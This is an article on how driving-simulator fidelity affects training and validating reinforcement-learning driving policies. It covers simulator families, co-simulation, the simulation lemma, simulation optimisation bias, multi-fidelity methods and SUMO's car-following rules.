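# Simulator fidelity in training and validating reinforcement-learning agents for autonomous driving

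## What a driving simulator computes and what fidelity means

In research on automated vehicles, a driving simulator is a program that computes, in small time steps, how a road scene changes and what a vehicle's sensors would register. Engineers use simulators to train driving policies and to test them before using them on roads. A policy is the learned function that turns what the vehicle observes into a driving action, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. Reinforcement learning is one way to produce a policy. A training program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts the policy towards the actions that scored well.

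Trial and error with a real car is slow and dangerous, so most of it happens in software. But every simulator simplifies something, and none is fast, visually realistic and physically accurate at once. A policy may therefore perform worse on a real vehicle than it did in simulation. Researchers call this difference the sim-to-real gap, and its size depends on what the simulator gets wrong and how heavily the policy relies on those things.

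### Learning to drive by trial and error

*Prompt-Driven Domain Adaptation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving via In-Context RL* (Khurram, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) sets out the learning problem in its usual form. At each time step $t$, the world is in a state $S_t$, which includes the position and speed of every road user and the colour of every traffic light. The policy picks an action $A_t$. A transition function then produces the next state, and a reward function assigns it a number. The cycle repeats until the episode ends, for example when the car arrives or hits something. A real car never has the full state, since a parked van can hide a pedestrian. The policy instead gets an observation, the part of the state that the car's sensors pick up. In these terms, a simulator is the transition function plus whatever turns states into observations.

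Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The standard algorithms, reviewed individually in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025), shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so they maximise the expected value of $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$ With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value. Those 100 steps could cover five seconds of driving or nearly two minutes, depending on the simulator's time step, so the time step affects how far ahead the trained policy plans.

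Rewards can be very crude. *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandva and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator that runs many simplified traffic scenes at once on a graphics processor. By default, each simulated road user earns 1 for reaching its goal and 0 otherwise, and the goal is the real vehicle's last position in the recording used to create the scene. This reward indicates only whether the road user arrived, not how it should drive, so the policy has to reach the goal by chance many times before it can learn much.

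This is part of why training takes so many steps. Kazemkhani and colleagues say multi-agent learning needs billions. Their training code runs 30 million steps an hour on a consumer graphics card. It takes 15 hours, or roughly 450 million steps, to produce policies that reach 95% of their goals in 1,000 recorded scenarios, a success rate they call far below that of human drivers. Most other work in the field also needs many steps. Of the roughly 100 papers that Delavari and colleagues reviewed, more than 80% used model-free methods, which learn from raw experience without first building a model of how the world responds.

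At 20 steps per second, a billion steps would take one car about 19 months of continuous driving, but a fleet of a thousand cars could finish them in under a day. The obstacle is collisions rather than the amount of driving, because an untrained policy acts more or less at random and learns to avoid collisions by having them. After a change to the reward or the network, much of that learning may have to start over.

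### One time step

*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduces an open-source simulator, built on a game engine, for developing, training and validating driving systems. According to CARLA's *Foundations*, a server program runs the simulated world, and a client program, the researcher's own code, sends it instructions. If the client requests steps of 0.05 seconds and the ego vehicle, the one the policy controls, is travelling at 10 metres per second, the vehicle moves half a metre in each step.

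During each simulation step in CARLA, the other road users move, usually controlled by a module named Traffic Manager that follows fixed behavioural rules. The server computes how the ego vehicle responds to the throttle, brake and steering command from the previous step, taking into account wheel friction, suspension and centre of mass. It divides this calculation into substeps because physics must be computed at shorter intervals than camera images. According to CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step*, the default limit is 0.01 seconds per substep, so a 0.05-second step takes five, and with longer substeps the computed speed starts to drift. The server then renders camera images and computes lidar points from the new positions. The client passes these to the policy, which picks the next command, and the training code gives a reward for the state that the ego vehicle has just reached.

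The order of these operations matters. Recent versions of CarSim, a commercial package that models vehicle motion in detail, place all moving objects at the start of a step, before the driving controls run, because the controls could otherwise respond to positions from one step earlier. CARLA's default settings can cause a similar lag. The server runs as fast as it can without waiting for the client, so the scene has already changed by the time a slow policy acts, and two runs of the same test may differ. Researchers who want repeatable results have to use synchronous mode, in which the server waits for a "tick" from the client, fix the step length, and reload the world before each repetition.

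Step lengths differ widely between programs. SUMO, a microscopic traffic simulator from the German Aerospace Center, moves each vehicle individually through a road network, and its *Basic Definition* gives a default step of one second. An example file in CARLA's *CarSim Integration* sets CarSim's step to 0.0005 seconds. One simulated second therefore takes one step in SUMO, 20 in the CARLA example and 2,000 in CarSim. Long steps can visibly affect the results. If a car in SUMO brakes from 4.5 metres per second to a standstill within one step, it stops on the spot under the default update rule, but rolls another 2.25 metres under an optional rule that holds acceleration constant during the step, which is enough to turn a near miss into a collision.

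### Three kinds of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a part of a simulator matches its real counterpart. It makes little sense to ask for the fidelity of a simulator as a whole. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) defines the term as accuracy in "selected properties" of the reference system, so a judgment of fidelity depends mostly on which properties are selected. For a driving policy, three properties matter: what the sensors deliver, how the vehicle moves, and how other road users behave. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler et al., 2026) divides fidelity in nearly the same way, into sensing, vehicle dynamics and interactions with the environment.

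Researchers have studied perception more than vehicle actuation or the behaviour of traffic participants. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving tests. Of these, 84 dealt only with perception, 21 only with actuation and 15 only with traffic participants' behaviour, although another 51 dealt with the wider driving scenario.

Low fidelity in vehicle motion is easiest to see in an equation. Many fast simulators use a kinematic bicycle model, in which speed and steering alone fix the path. GPUDrive includes a simplified version that updates the car's heading $\theta$ as

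$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + s_t\left(v_t \Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2} a_t \Delta t^2\right)$$

where $v$ is speed, $a$ is acceleration and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. The bracket is the distance covered during the step, and the steering command $s$ sets how much the heading changes per metre. Nothing in the formula refers to grip. A car that took a bend of 10 metres' radius at 20 metres per second would need a sideways acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, about four times gravity. A real road car would slide. The formula turns it anyway, and it turns a lorry exactly as it turns a hatchback, because vehicle length doesn't appear either. There is a good reason to accept this. The formula runs backwards, so researchers can compute which commands would have produced a recorded human drive, and Kazemkhani and colleagues found that those commands reproduced the recorded paths more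 closely than commands worked out with their more detailed default model.

A simulator can also do well on one kind of fidelity and badly on another. Florencio, Fernandes and Costa, in *Fooling the Model, Failing the Road*, compared SUMO and CARLA with acceleration readings from a phone on the windscreen of a real car. They rebuilt the same road in both programs, sent one vehicle along it and compared the distribution of readings. SUMO's accelerations were closer to the real ones in both normal and aggressive driving, even though CARLA has a 3D physics engine and SUMO moves vehicles around a flat map without one.

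The researchers did not test why CARLA was less realistic on this measure. They suspect that its default driver may control the car less steadily than SUMO's driver model does, and they think a better driving script might help. If they are right, the result reflects CARLA's default driver more than its physics. The test was also narrow, with one route, no other traffic and a flat map that left CARLA's third dimension unused. Neither simulator matched the real trip time. The real drivers took about 260 seconds in normal driving, while CARLA's took 407 and SUMO's 504. Still, the result is a useful warning against judging fidelity by appearance. SUMO produces no camera or lidar data, so a policy that steers from images can't run in it, yet it was the more realistic of the two on this measure.

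### The families of simulators

Much of this unevenness is historical. *A Survey of Simulators for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) traces the older programs to the 1990s, when road planners used traffic simulators and car manufacturers used vehicle-dynamics packages. Planners wanted congestion and capacity figures and had no use for tyre forces. Manufacturers wanted to know how changing the suspension would affect handling, and they supplied the measured data that made packages such as CarSim and CarMaker accurate. Simulators with realistic images needed better graphics cards and became common only after 2013.

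Researchers classify driving simulators according to what they need from them. *DynLimit* (2026), a benchmark for driving near the limits of grip, distinguishes them mainly by the fidelity of the vehicle model. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) groups them by level of detail. It recommends fast simulators without images for reinforcement learning that takes billions of steps, and sensor-level simulators such as CARLA where perception matters. The table below combines these classifications. Its last two rows cover the newer families: GPU-batched simulators, which run many simplified scenes in parallel on a graphics processor, and neural reconstruction simulators, which use a learned 3D model of the scene to re-render recorded drives from new viewpoints.

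| Family | What the policy observes | How the vehicle moves | Who controls the traffic | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopic traffic simulator (SUMO, Vissim) | Positions, speeds and lanes as numbers | Along lanes, at a speed set by a driver rule | Driver rules | Low, even for a whole town |
| Game-engine simulator (CARLA, BeamNG.tech) | Synthetic camera, lidar and radar data, or exact positions | Physics engine with wheels and suspension | Rules, scripts or a linked traffic simulator | High, mostly for rendering |
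| Vehicle-dynamics package (CarSim, CarMaker) | Mainly the vehicle's own motion and forces | Detailed tyres, suspension, steering and drivetrain | Usually scripts, often no traffic at all | Modest computing, but very short steps, a licence and measured vehicle data |
| GPU-batched simulator (GPUDrive, Waymax) | Nearby road points and road users; simple lidar in GPUDrive | Usually a bicycle model | Recordings, driver rules or learned policies | Lowest per step |
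| Neural reconstruction simulator (UniSim, VISTA) | Sensor data re-rendered from real drives | A separate vehicle model, often simple | Mostly recordings, sometimes edited | High, and each scene needs a recorded drive |

The computing requirements give only a rough ranking, and the differences can be smaller than the labels suggest. Sorokin and colleagues ran complete driving software in pairs of simulators, one detailed and one simplified. The simplified one was between 1.8 and 4 times faster, a much smaller speed-up than a GPU-batched simulator gets from running hundreds of scenes together.

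### Joining simulators together

Engineers can connect simulators that are each good at one thing, an approach called co-simulation. In the system that Khurram and colleagues built, SUMO determines where the surrounding vehicles go, and CARLA supplies the images and sensor data. A bridging program synchronizes the two, so that when a vehicle changes speed in SUMO, its counterpart in CARLA does too.

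External software can also simulate the vehicle's dynamics. With the CarSim link, CARLA forwards the policy's steering, throttle and brake commands to CarSim, which computes all the physics for that vehicle and sends back its new position and orientation. CARLA's *3rd Party Integrations* also covers Chrono, another source of vehicle dynamics. R-CARLA, which *DynLimit* cites, lets users swap the vehicle model.

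Connecting two simulators can introduce errors. With the SUMO link, the user has to choose which program controls the traffic lights. According to CARLA's *SUMO co-simulation*, the default is neither, and each vehicle then obeys only the lights of the program that created it, so two cars could meet at a junction when both have a green light. The CarSim link has a less obvious problem. The vehicle in CARLA is a placeholder whose dimensions may not match those of the vehicle in CarSim, so a policy that passes close to a parked car in CARLA may be doing so with a vehicle of the wrong width. Co-simulation also keeps the limitations of each program. For example, traffic from SUMO follows SUMO's driver rules however realistic the images are.

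### Training and validation

Most of what matters in driving shows up only in closed-loop tests, where the policy's actions change what it observes next. In an open-loop test, the policy processes a fixed recording, and the researcher compares its output with the human driver's actions. A policy that steers slightly too far left makes the same small error in every frame of the recording, but drifts out of its lane in a closed-loop test. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite several studies in which different inputs caused failures in the two kinds of test.

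Many simulators fall between the two. When a simulator replays recorded traffic around the ego vehicle, the loop is closed for the policy's own motion but open for the surrounding traffic. That traffic is realistic until the policy does something the original driver did not. If the policy brakes early, for example, the recorded car behind drives straight through the ego vehicle. Some simulators let recorded cars slow down for whatever is ahead, but those cars still can't swerve or negotiate.

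Simulator errors do different damage depending on when they occur. During training they shape the policy, and optimisation makes them worse than ordinary inaccuracies, because if a flaw earns reward, training tends to produce a policy that exploits it. A policy trained with a bicycle model may come to rely on swerves that no tyre could deliver. The rule-based simulated road users that Li and colleagues surveyed do little more than keep their distance and stop, so a policy trained among them may learn to cut in sharply because the car behind always brakes.

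During validation the policy is fixed, and simulator errors distort its test results. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish false confidence, where the simulator is more forgiving than a real road and fails to expose a real fault, from false alarms, where engineers try to fix a failure that would never happen on a real road. False confidence is especially likely when the same simulator is used for both training and validation, because a physically impossible swerve that the policy learned in training also works in the test.

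Sorokin and colleagues measured how often a simplified simulator gives a different pass/fail result from a detailed one. They tested two conventional driving systems, not reinforcement-learning policies, on 592 scenarios and ran every scenario in both simulators. The results agreed in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini, driving software that a Lexus test car uses in Estonia, and in 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion planner from Munich. In nearly all of the agreements, the driving system passed in both simulators. It failed in both in only 1.7% of all cases.

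The researchers write that the simplified simulators missed failures more often than they reported false ones, but the paper's precision and recall figures imply the reverse. Their other experiments give clearer evidence that misses are common. When they reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simplified simulator, 20% of the emergency-braking cases and 16% of the FrenetiX cases failed in the detailed one. In a scenario where another car cuts in, a search that used only the simplified simulator ran about 600 tests each time and found no failure that CARLA confirmed. A search in CARLA alone found about 129 failures in half as many tests. The researchers checked the simplified simulators only against another simulator, so these figures show how much the choice of simulator matters, but not which simulator's results would hold on a real road.

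Validation can use a slower simulator than training because it requires less simulation. One validation study took some 27,000 simulated runs and 480 hours of computing, whereas training a policy can take hundreds of millions of steps. Developers therefore often train in one simulator and test in another, but this does not settle how good the testing simulator has to be. Only 61 of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped reported measurements from more than one of four areas: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. In the rest, it would be hard to trace a wrong verdict on a driving system to a cause such as a flawed lidar model.

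## What theory says about simulator error and simulator speed

Small simulator errors at each time step can grow into a large error over a whole drive, because each step starts from the errors of the last one. The simulation lemma gives an upper bound on this growth. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the original version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, for a learning algorithm that builds its own model of an unknown environment. They needed to know how accurate the model had to be for a plan that worked in it to also work in the real environment. The same question arises when the model is a driving simulator written by someone else.

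### The simulation lemma

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a simpler modern form of the lemma. It compares the same policy in a real environment and a simulator that share states, actions and a discount factor $\gamma$, with rewards between 0 and 1. The simulator's reward error, $\epsilon_R$, is the largest difference in reward in any state. Its transition error, $\epsilon_T$, is the largest difference in next-state probabilities from any state, summed over all possible next states. If a simulator understates the chance of a skid by one percentage point, $\epsilon_T$ is at least 0.02, because the simulator also overstates the chance of other outcomes by a total of one point.

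The proof looks at a single step. The value of a state is the reward now plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state, so there are three places where the two environments can differ. The reward now may differ, by at most $\epsilon_R$. The car may end up in a different next state. At most $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability moves, and no state is worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so this adds at most $\gamma\epsilon_T/2(1-\gamma)$. Finally, the value of the state that the car reaches may itself be wrong, by at most the worst-case error $\Delta$, which the discount shrinks to $\gamma\Delta$. Together these give

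$$\Delta \le \epsilon_R + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma\Delta$$

Moving $\gamma\Delta$ to the left and dividing by $1-\gamma$ produces the lemma:

$$\Delta \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 100, which is also the highest possible score, and its square is 10,000. An error of 0.01 in every reward therefore changes the score by at most 1 point out of 100. But if the simulator misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, the bound is 99 points, which rules out almost nothing. To keep the bound below 1 point, the simulator could misplace only about one part in 10,000. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches the same general conclusion, that errors in the reward matter much less than errors in how the world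 moves. Rescaling the reward doesn't help, because the bound grows in proportion to the maximum reward in the version that *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives.

Part of the problem is double counting. The proof lets the same 1% go wrong at every step, although a drive that has already diverged can't diverge again. Lobel and Parr track how much the two sets of possible drives still overlap and get a smaller bound:

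$$\Delta \le \frac{\epsilon_R + \dfrac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)}}{1-\gamma+\dfrac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2}}$$

For the same 1% error, this gives about 50 points instead of 99. No better bound is possible from these two numbers alone, because Lobel and Parr construct a pair of environments that differ by exactly this much. In a driving version of their example, a car earns 1 point per step until it crashes and nothing afterwards. If the real car has a 1% chance of crashing at each step and the simulator leaves out that risk, the simulated score is 100 and the real one is about 50.

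### Why the lemma cannot certify a vehicle

The lemma depends on the simulator's worst error in any state, including states that the policy never reaches. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version that averages the error over the states the policy visits in the simulator. This is much more reasonable, but calculating the average still requires knowing how the real car would behave in each of those states. Another version, in the model-based survey, uses the average error on the model's training data and adds a penalty for how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data. A simulator fitted to recordings of careful human drivers may be accurate for careful driving but much less accurate for a policy that follows other cars at half the distance.

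The lemma's measure of error is also poorly suited to vehicles. Suppose the real car ends a step at 10.00 metres and the simulated one at 10.01. If both outcomes are certain, their probability distributions don't overlap, and $\epsilon_T$ takes its maximum value of 2, the same as if the cars had ended far apart. Lobel and Parr mention related work on transition functions in which small changes have only small effects, but driving isn't always like that, because a near miss and a collision can start from almost the same position.

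Even a very tight guarantee on the score would allow frequent crashes. Suppose somebody proved that the same car's simulated score, at 20 steps per second, was within 0.1 points of its real one. The real car could still crash about once every 80 minutes while the simulated car never crashed, because a score discounted at 0.99 per step mostly covers the next few seconds.

The assumption that the two environments share the same states has a more basic problem. Lin and Sun (2025), in *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a robot may register the same state on snow and on dry ground but move differently. They say CARLA has this problem because it renders scenes in detail but models changes in tyre grip poorly, which makes policies unstable on slippery roads. The lemma is still a good guide to which errors to worry about, but I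 know of no way to turn it into a safety case for a car.

### Why trained policies score better than they deserve

The simulator's error could raise or lower the score of a policy chosen in advance. Training, however, selects a policy for its score in the simulator, so it tends to favor policies whose scores the error happens to raise, and this effect grows as the search widens. Suppose ten policies would all score 80 on the road, and the simulator adds an independent random error to each score, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The best of the ten will typically score about 88 in the simulator, and the best of a thousand such policies about 96.

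Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this simulation optimisation bias. They consider a simulator with uncertain parameters $\xi$, such as masses, friction coefficients and delays. The training program draws $n$ sets of parameters and looks for the policy settings $\theta$ with the highest average score $\hat{J}_n$ across them. The bias is

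$$b = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_\theta \hat{J}_n(\theta)\right] - \max_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right] \ge 0$$

The first term is the winning policy's score in the sampled simulators, averaged over many possible samples. The second is the best score any policy could achieve across all parameter values. The bias can't be negative, because in every sample the winner scores at least as well as the truly best policy, whose sampled score matches its true score on average.

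Sampling more simulators reduces the bias. In the paper's toy example, a person in a catapult is on either Mars or Venus, without knowing which, and has to set the spring to fly as low as possible. With 30 sampled planets, the bias is still about 0.9 metres in height. For real training, Muratore and colleagues use a stopping rule. They train a candidate policy, train several reference policies in freshly sampled simulators, and measure how far each reference beats the candidate in the simulators that reference was trained in. If the gap might be too large, they start again with more simulators.

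The method was tested on two laboratory machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. Policies trained with a single set of parameters solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed all but two of the ball trials and every pole trial. Policies trained across many parameter settings, with this method or an older one, usually worked.

The theory covers only errors that vary between the sampled simulators. If they all use a kinematic bicycle model, none will produce a skid, however many are sampled. Muratore and colleagues assume that the real system lies within the range of the simulated ones, and they admit that nobody can guarantee this. In their experiments, all the policies lost more performance on the real cart than on the ball machine, and the researchers suspect the cause was a badly worn plastic gear that their simulator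 did not model.

This worry is much older than deep learning. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) credits the roboticist Rodney Brooks with an early discussion of robots that overfit to effects found only in simulation.

The same bias affects the choice of which policy to deploy. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025) repeated a training run for a humanoid robot, in which the reward peaked around the 3,000th iteration, dipped, then fluctuated within a band until the 20,000th. Any policy saved in that band is a candidate, and Khor and Weng argue that the one with the highest simulated reward is not necessarily the best choice. They give extra weight, within a fixed limit, to the states where each policy did badly, and rank policies by the resulting worst-case score. They report that this worked in laboratory tests of walking robots. Their proof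 that it ranks policies at least as well as the plain score is less convincing, because it assumes that the reweighting always reduces variance. For a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, extra weight on failures increases the variance.

### Speed against accuracy on a fixed budget

An accurate simulator has another kind of error, which comes from running it too few times. Suppose an engineer wants to estimate a policy's success rate. If $b$ is the simulator's bias, $\sigma$ is the spread of a single run and $n$ is the number of runs, the typical error of the estimate is

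$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

More runs shrink the second term but don't change the first. A fast simulator allows enough runs to make the second term tiny, while a slow, accurate one has a small first term but may leave the second large.

The numbers in this table are made up for illustration. The fast simulator takes 1 second per run and has a bias of 5 percentage points. The slow one takes 100 seconds per run and has a bias of 1 point. The policy succeeds about 90% of the time, so the standard deviation of a single run's outcome is about 30 points.

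| Computing budget | Runs, fast simulator | Typical error, fast | Runs, slow simulator | Typical error, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) | 1,000 | 5.1 points | 10 | 9.5 points |
| 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) | 10,000 | 5.0 points | 100 | 3.2 points |
| 100,000 seconds (28 hours) | 100,000 | 5.0 points | 1,000 | 1.4 points |

The fast simulator is the better choice for budgets up to about an hour. Beyond that, more computing time barely improves its results. That cutoff depends heavily on the difference in speed. If the slow simulator took 4 seconds per run instead of 100, it would be the better choice for any budget over two minutes. The simplified simulators that Sorokin and colleagues tested were only 1.8 to 4 times faster than the detailed one. At those ratios, a simplified simulator has to be nearly as accurate to be worth using for validation.

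Rare failures require more runs, since a policy that fails once in 1,000 runs on average may not fail at all in the first 1,000. Khor and Weng describe a standard remedy, importance sampling, in which engineers simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur and then give those results less weight to compensate. This reduces the sampling error in either kind of simulator, but not the bias.

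Training doesn't produce a usable policy if it runs for too few steps. GPUDrive's training code runs a billion steps in about 33 hours, while a simulator a hundred times slower would need more than four months. This is a strong case for training in the fast simulator, even though training makes the simulator's bias worse by favouring policies that benefit from that bias.

### Exploring cheaply and correcting expensively

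Multi-fidelity reinforcement learning uses several simulators in one training run. The policy explores mostly in simulators that need little compute per step, and a smaller number of steps in simulators that need more compute correct what it has learned.

Cutler, Walsh and How (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Fidelity Simulators*, arrange simulators in order of fidelity, with the real world at the top. The algorithm starts at the bottom. When it has found the best policy at one level, it moves up and uses the values it has learned to guide what it tries. If it then reaches a situation that it hasn't explored enough at the level below, it passes its new data down and continues learning there. For example, the simulator for their remote-controlled car might favour tight turns that make the real car spin out. The algorithm can then return to the simulator and look for the best path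 that avoids such turns, without using more trials on the real car.

Cutler and colleagues' method defines fidelity by comparing, for each state and action, the best achievable score in the faster simulator with that in the slower one. Fidelity falls as the largest difference grows. The faster simulator may overrate an action by any amount, but if it underrates one by more than a set tolerance, its fidelity is minus infinity and the method can't use it. An optimistic simulator inflates a trained policy's score, but the method needs that optimism to discard actions safely. An action that looks bad even in an optimistic simulator will also be bad in reality, so there is no need to try it there.

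In a small example, the algorithm has to find the best of five actions, and the two that look best in the simulators are not the best at the top level. Without simulators, it needs 100 trials at the top level. If it can only move up the chain, it needs 80, and if it can also move back down, it needs 60. In the experiments with the remote-controlled car, the method also found near-optimal driving policies with fewer real trials than one-way transfer or learning without simulators.

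*A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (Liu, Neary and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent method that does not rely on optimism. The policy first collects a few episodes in the high-fidelity environment. The program then resets the low-fidelity simulator to the same starting states and reruns the policy with the same random numbers, which gives each high-fidelity episode a low-fidelity match. It also runs many unrelated low-fidelity episodes to estimate the average. If the matched episodes come out above that average, the high-fidelity episodes were probably high by chance too, and the algorithm corrects for this. The low-fidelity data serve only as a control variate, which reduces noise, so errors in the low-fidelity simulator don't steer the policy towards the wrong goal. Liu, Neary and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, training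 converges to a locally optimal policy in the high-fidelity environment, however inaccurate the low-fidelity simulator is.

Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the idea to PPO, a widely used training algorithm, and tested it on simulated walking robots and a real robot arm. The arm started with a policy trained in simulation that succeeded in picking up a real cube 40% of the time. After 80 updates with four real episodes each, the success rate was 91.7%, compared with 55% for ordinary PPO with the same amount of real data. The difference is large but rests on three training runs per method.

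In the walking tasks, the method beat PPO trained only on high-fidelity data in 14 of 16 settings and was never clearly worse. When policies transferred easily from the low-fidelity simulator, however, methods that trained directly on low-fidelity data gained more. The new version also loses part of the original guarantee, because it keeps resetting the twins to recorded states so that they don't drift from the high-fidelity episodes, and this can introduce some bias.

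The paper also gives a rule for dividing a fixed budget. If an expensive run costs $w$ times as much as a cheap one, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the twins, the best number of cheap runs per expensive run is

$$\nu = \max\left\{1,\ \sqrt{w\,\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}}\right\}$$

If the fast simulator runs 100 times faster than the slow one and their results have a correlation of 0.9, the best allocation is about 21 fast runs for each slow run. When this number falls to 1, the fast runs no longer help. At a speed ratio of 4, the correlation has to exceed 0.45 before extra fast runs are worthwhile. At 1.8 it has to exceed 0.6, which is about what was measured over whole episodes on the robot arm. The speed-ups that Sorokin and colleagues found are therefore near the low end of what this method can use. GPU-batched simulators offer much larger speed-ups, which the method can use if their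 results correlate with those of the slow simulator.

### Driving simulators do not form a ladder

Driving simulators differ in what they model, so they don't form the cascade of increasing fidelity that the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes in the multi-fidelity approach. When Khurram and colleagues connected SUMO to CARLA, each program supplied what the other lacked, so neither was simply the better version. Cutler and colleagues require every state in the lower-fidelity simulator to correspond to states in the higher-fidelity one, though the lower-fidelity simulator may omit some variables. SUMO and CarSim each omit variables that the other includes, since CarSim models the vehicle in far more detail but often has no traffic.

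Both methods also need the same actions at every level. A policy that sends SUMO an acceleration and a lane change can't send the same command to CARLA, which expects throttle, brake and steering. An engineer can write a controller to translate between them, but the policy then learns to rely on that controller.

The optimism assumption holds for only some parts of a driving simulator. A bicycle model is optimistic about grip, much like the simplest simulator for the remote-controlled car, which assumed that every manoeuvre worked perfectly. Recorded traffic can be pessimistic, because the recorded cars don't react when the policy brakes early. The method of Cutler and colleagues could then reject early braking before testing it in a better simulator. A larger tolerance would prevent this but leave more bad actions to test at the slower, higher-fidelity levels.

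The faster simulator must be able to start from any recorded state. This is easier when the state comes from another simulator than when it comes from a real road, because a car's sensors don't register everything. An engineer also can't give simulated drivers the same random choices that real drivers made, which lowers the correlation the newer method depends on.

These methods look most promising for pairs of simulators that differ in only one respect, as in the walking experiments, where the faster simulator was a coarser version of the slower one, with longer physics steps and simpler collision shapes. The nearest equivalent for driving would be CARLA with its built-in vehicle physics as the faster simulator and CARLA linked to CarSim as the slower one, with the same roads, traffic and sensors in both. The low-fidelity simulators that Sorokin and colleagues describe usually simplify both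 sensing and vehicle motion, which makes it harder to keep the low- and high-fidelity simulators correlated.

The top of the chain, the real world, is the hardest part to carry over to full-size cars. Cutler and colleagues' algorithm tries actions in the real world that look good in simulation. When a remote-controlled car spins out, it does little harm and provides useful information, but the same trial on a public road could kill someone. Developers can make the corrections in a detailed simulator instead, but the policy then inherits that simulator's errors.

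## Traffic simulators compared with recorded traffic

A traffic simulator has to model how other drivers behave. Programs such as SUMO do this with written rules, while newer models learn from recordings of real traffic. Comparisons of both with recorded driving are informative about ordinary traffic, but much less so about how people would react to a car that drives oddly.

### How SUMO moves a vehicle

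In each time step, SUMO gives every vehicle a new speed and moves it along its lane. The speed comes from a car-following rule, published by Stefan Krauss and colleagues in 1997, that calculates the highest speed at which a driver could still stop in time if the car ahead braked.

Suppose the leader drives at $v_l$ and the follower at $v$, with a gap $g$ between them. Both can brake at a rate $b$, and the follower needs a reaction time $\tau$ first. The follower covers $v\tau$ while reacting and $v^2/2b$ while braking, and the leader covers $v_l^2/2b$. The follower stops in time if

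$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le g + \frac{v_l^2}{2b}$$

Rearranging this gives the safe speed, where $\bar v$ is the average of the two cars' current speeds:

$$v_{\text{safe}} = v_l + \frac{g - v_l\tau}{\bar v/b + \tau}$$

Suppose a leader is travelling at 10 metres per second and a follower is 20 metres behind at 15 metres per second. Both can brake at 4.5 metres per second squared, and the follower's reaction time is 1 second. The numerator is 20 − 10 = 10 metres. The average speed is 12.5 metres per second, so the denominator is 12.5/4.5 + 1, or about 3.8 seconds. The safe speed is therefore 10 + 10/3.8, or about 12.6 metres per second. If the leader then braked to a standstill, the follower would stop with about 0.7 metres to spare at the safe speed, but would hit the leader at 15 metres per second.

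SUMO's current default keeps this idea but adjusts the formula for discrete time steps and for cars with different brakes. It also subtracts a minimum standing distance from the gap, so that cars in a queue don't touch.

SUMO uses the lowest of three speeds: the safe speed, the speed the driver wants and the speed the car can reach in one step. It then subtracts a random amount to imitate imperfect driving. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) used an average imperfection of 0.5 and an average maximum acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. With those values, the follower in the example loses up to 1 metre per second in a one-second step and ends up at between 11.6 and 12.6 metres per second. Because the imperfection only slows drivers, it can produce traffic jams without an outside cause, as happens on real motorways, but it can't make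 a driver follow too closely.

A second model handles lane changes. A vehicle may change lanes to follow its route, make room for another vehicle, go faster or obey a keep-right rule, but only if the gaps in the new lane are safe. In SUMO's default version, LC2013, the vehicle moves to the new lane instantly. An alternative, SL2015, divides each lane into strips so that vehicles move across gradually.

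SUMO stores which paths through a junction have priority over others. A vehicle without priority compares its expected arrival time with those of the vehicles it must yield to, and brakes if the times conflict. Traffic lights and stop signs add further rules.

### What the rules leave out

Besides sensor data, SUMO leaves out tyre forces, so its cars can brake as hard as their settings allow without ever skidding.

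Movement away from the lane network is also largely missing. Liang found that SUMO couldn't represent driveways, car parks or lanes that vary in width. Its drivers don't reverse, make three-point turns or inch forward in a queue to claim a gap, and they park only where the user has defined a parking area. Pedestrians keep to pavements and crossings, and cyclists don't ride against the traffic.

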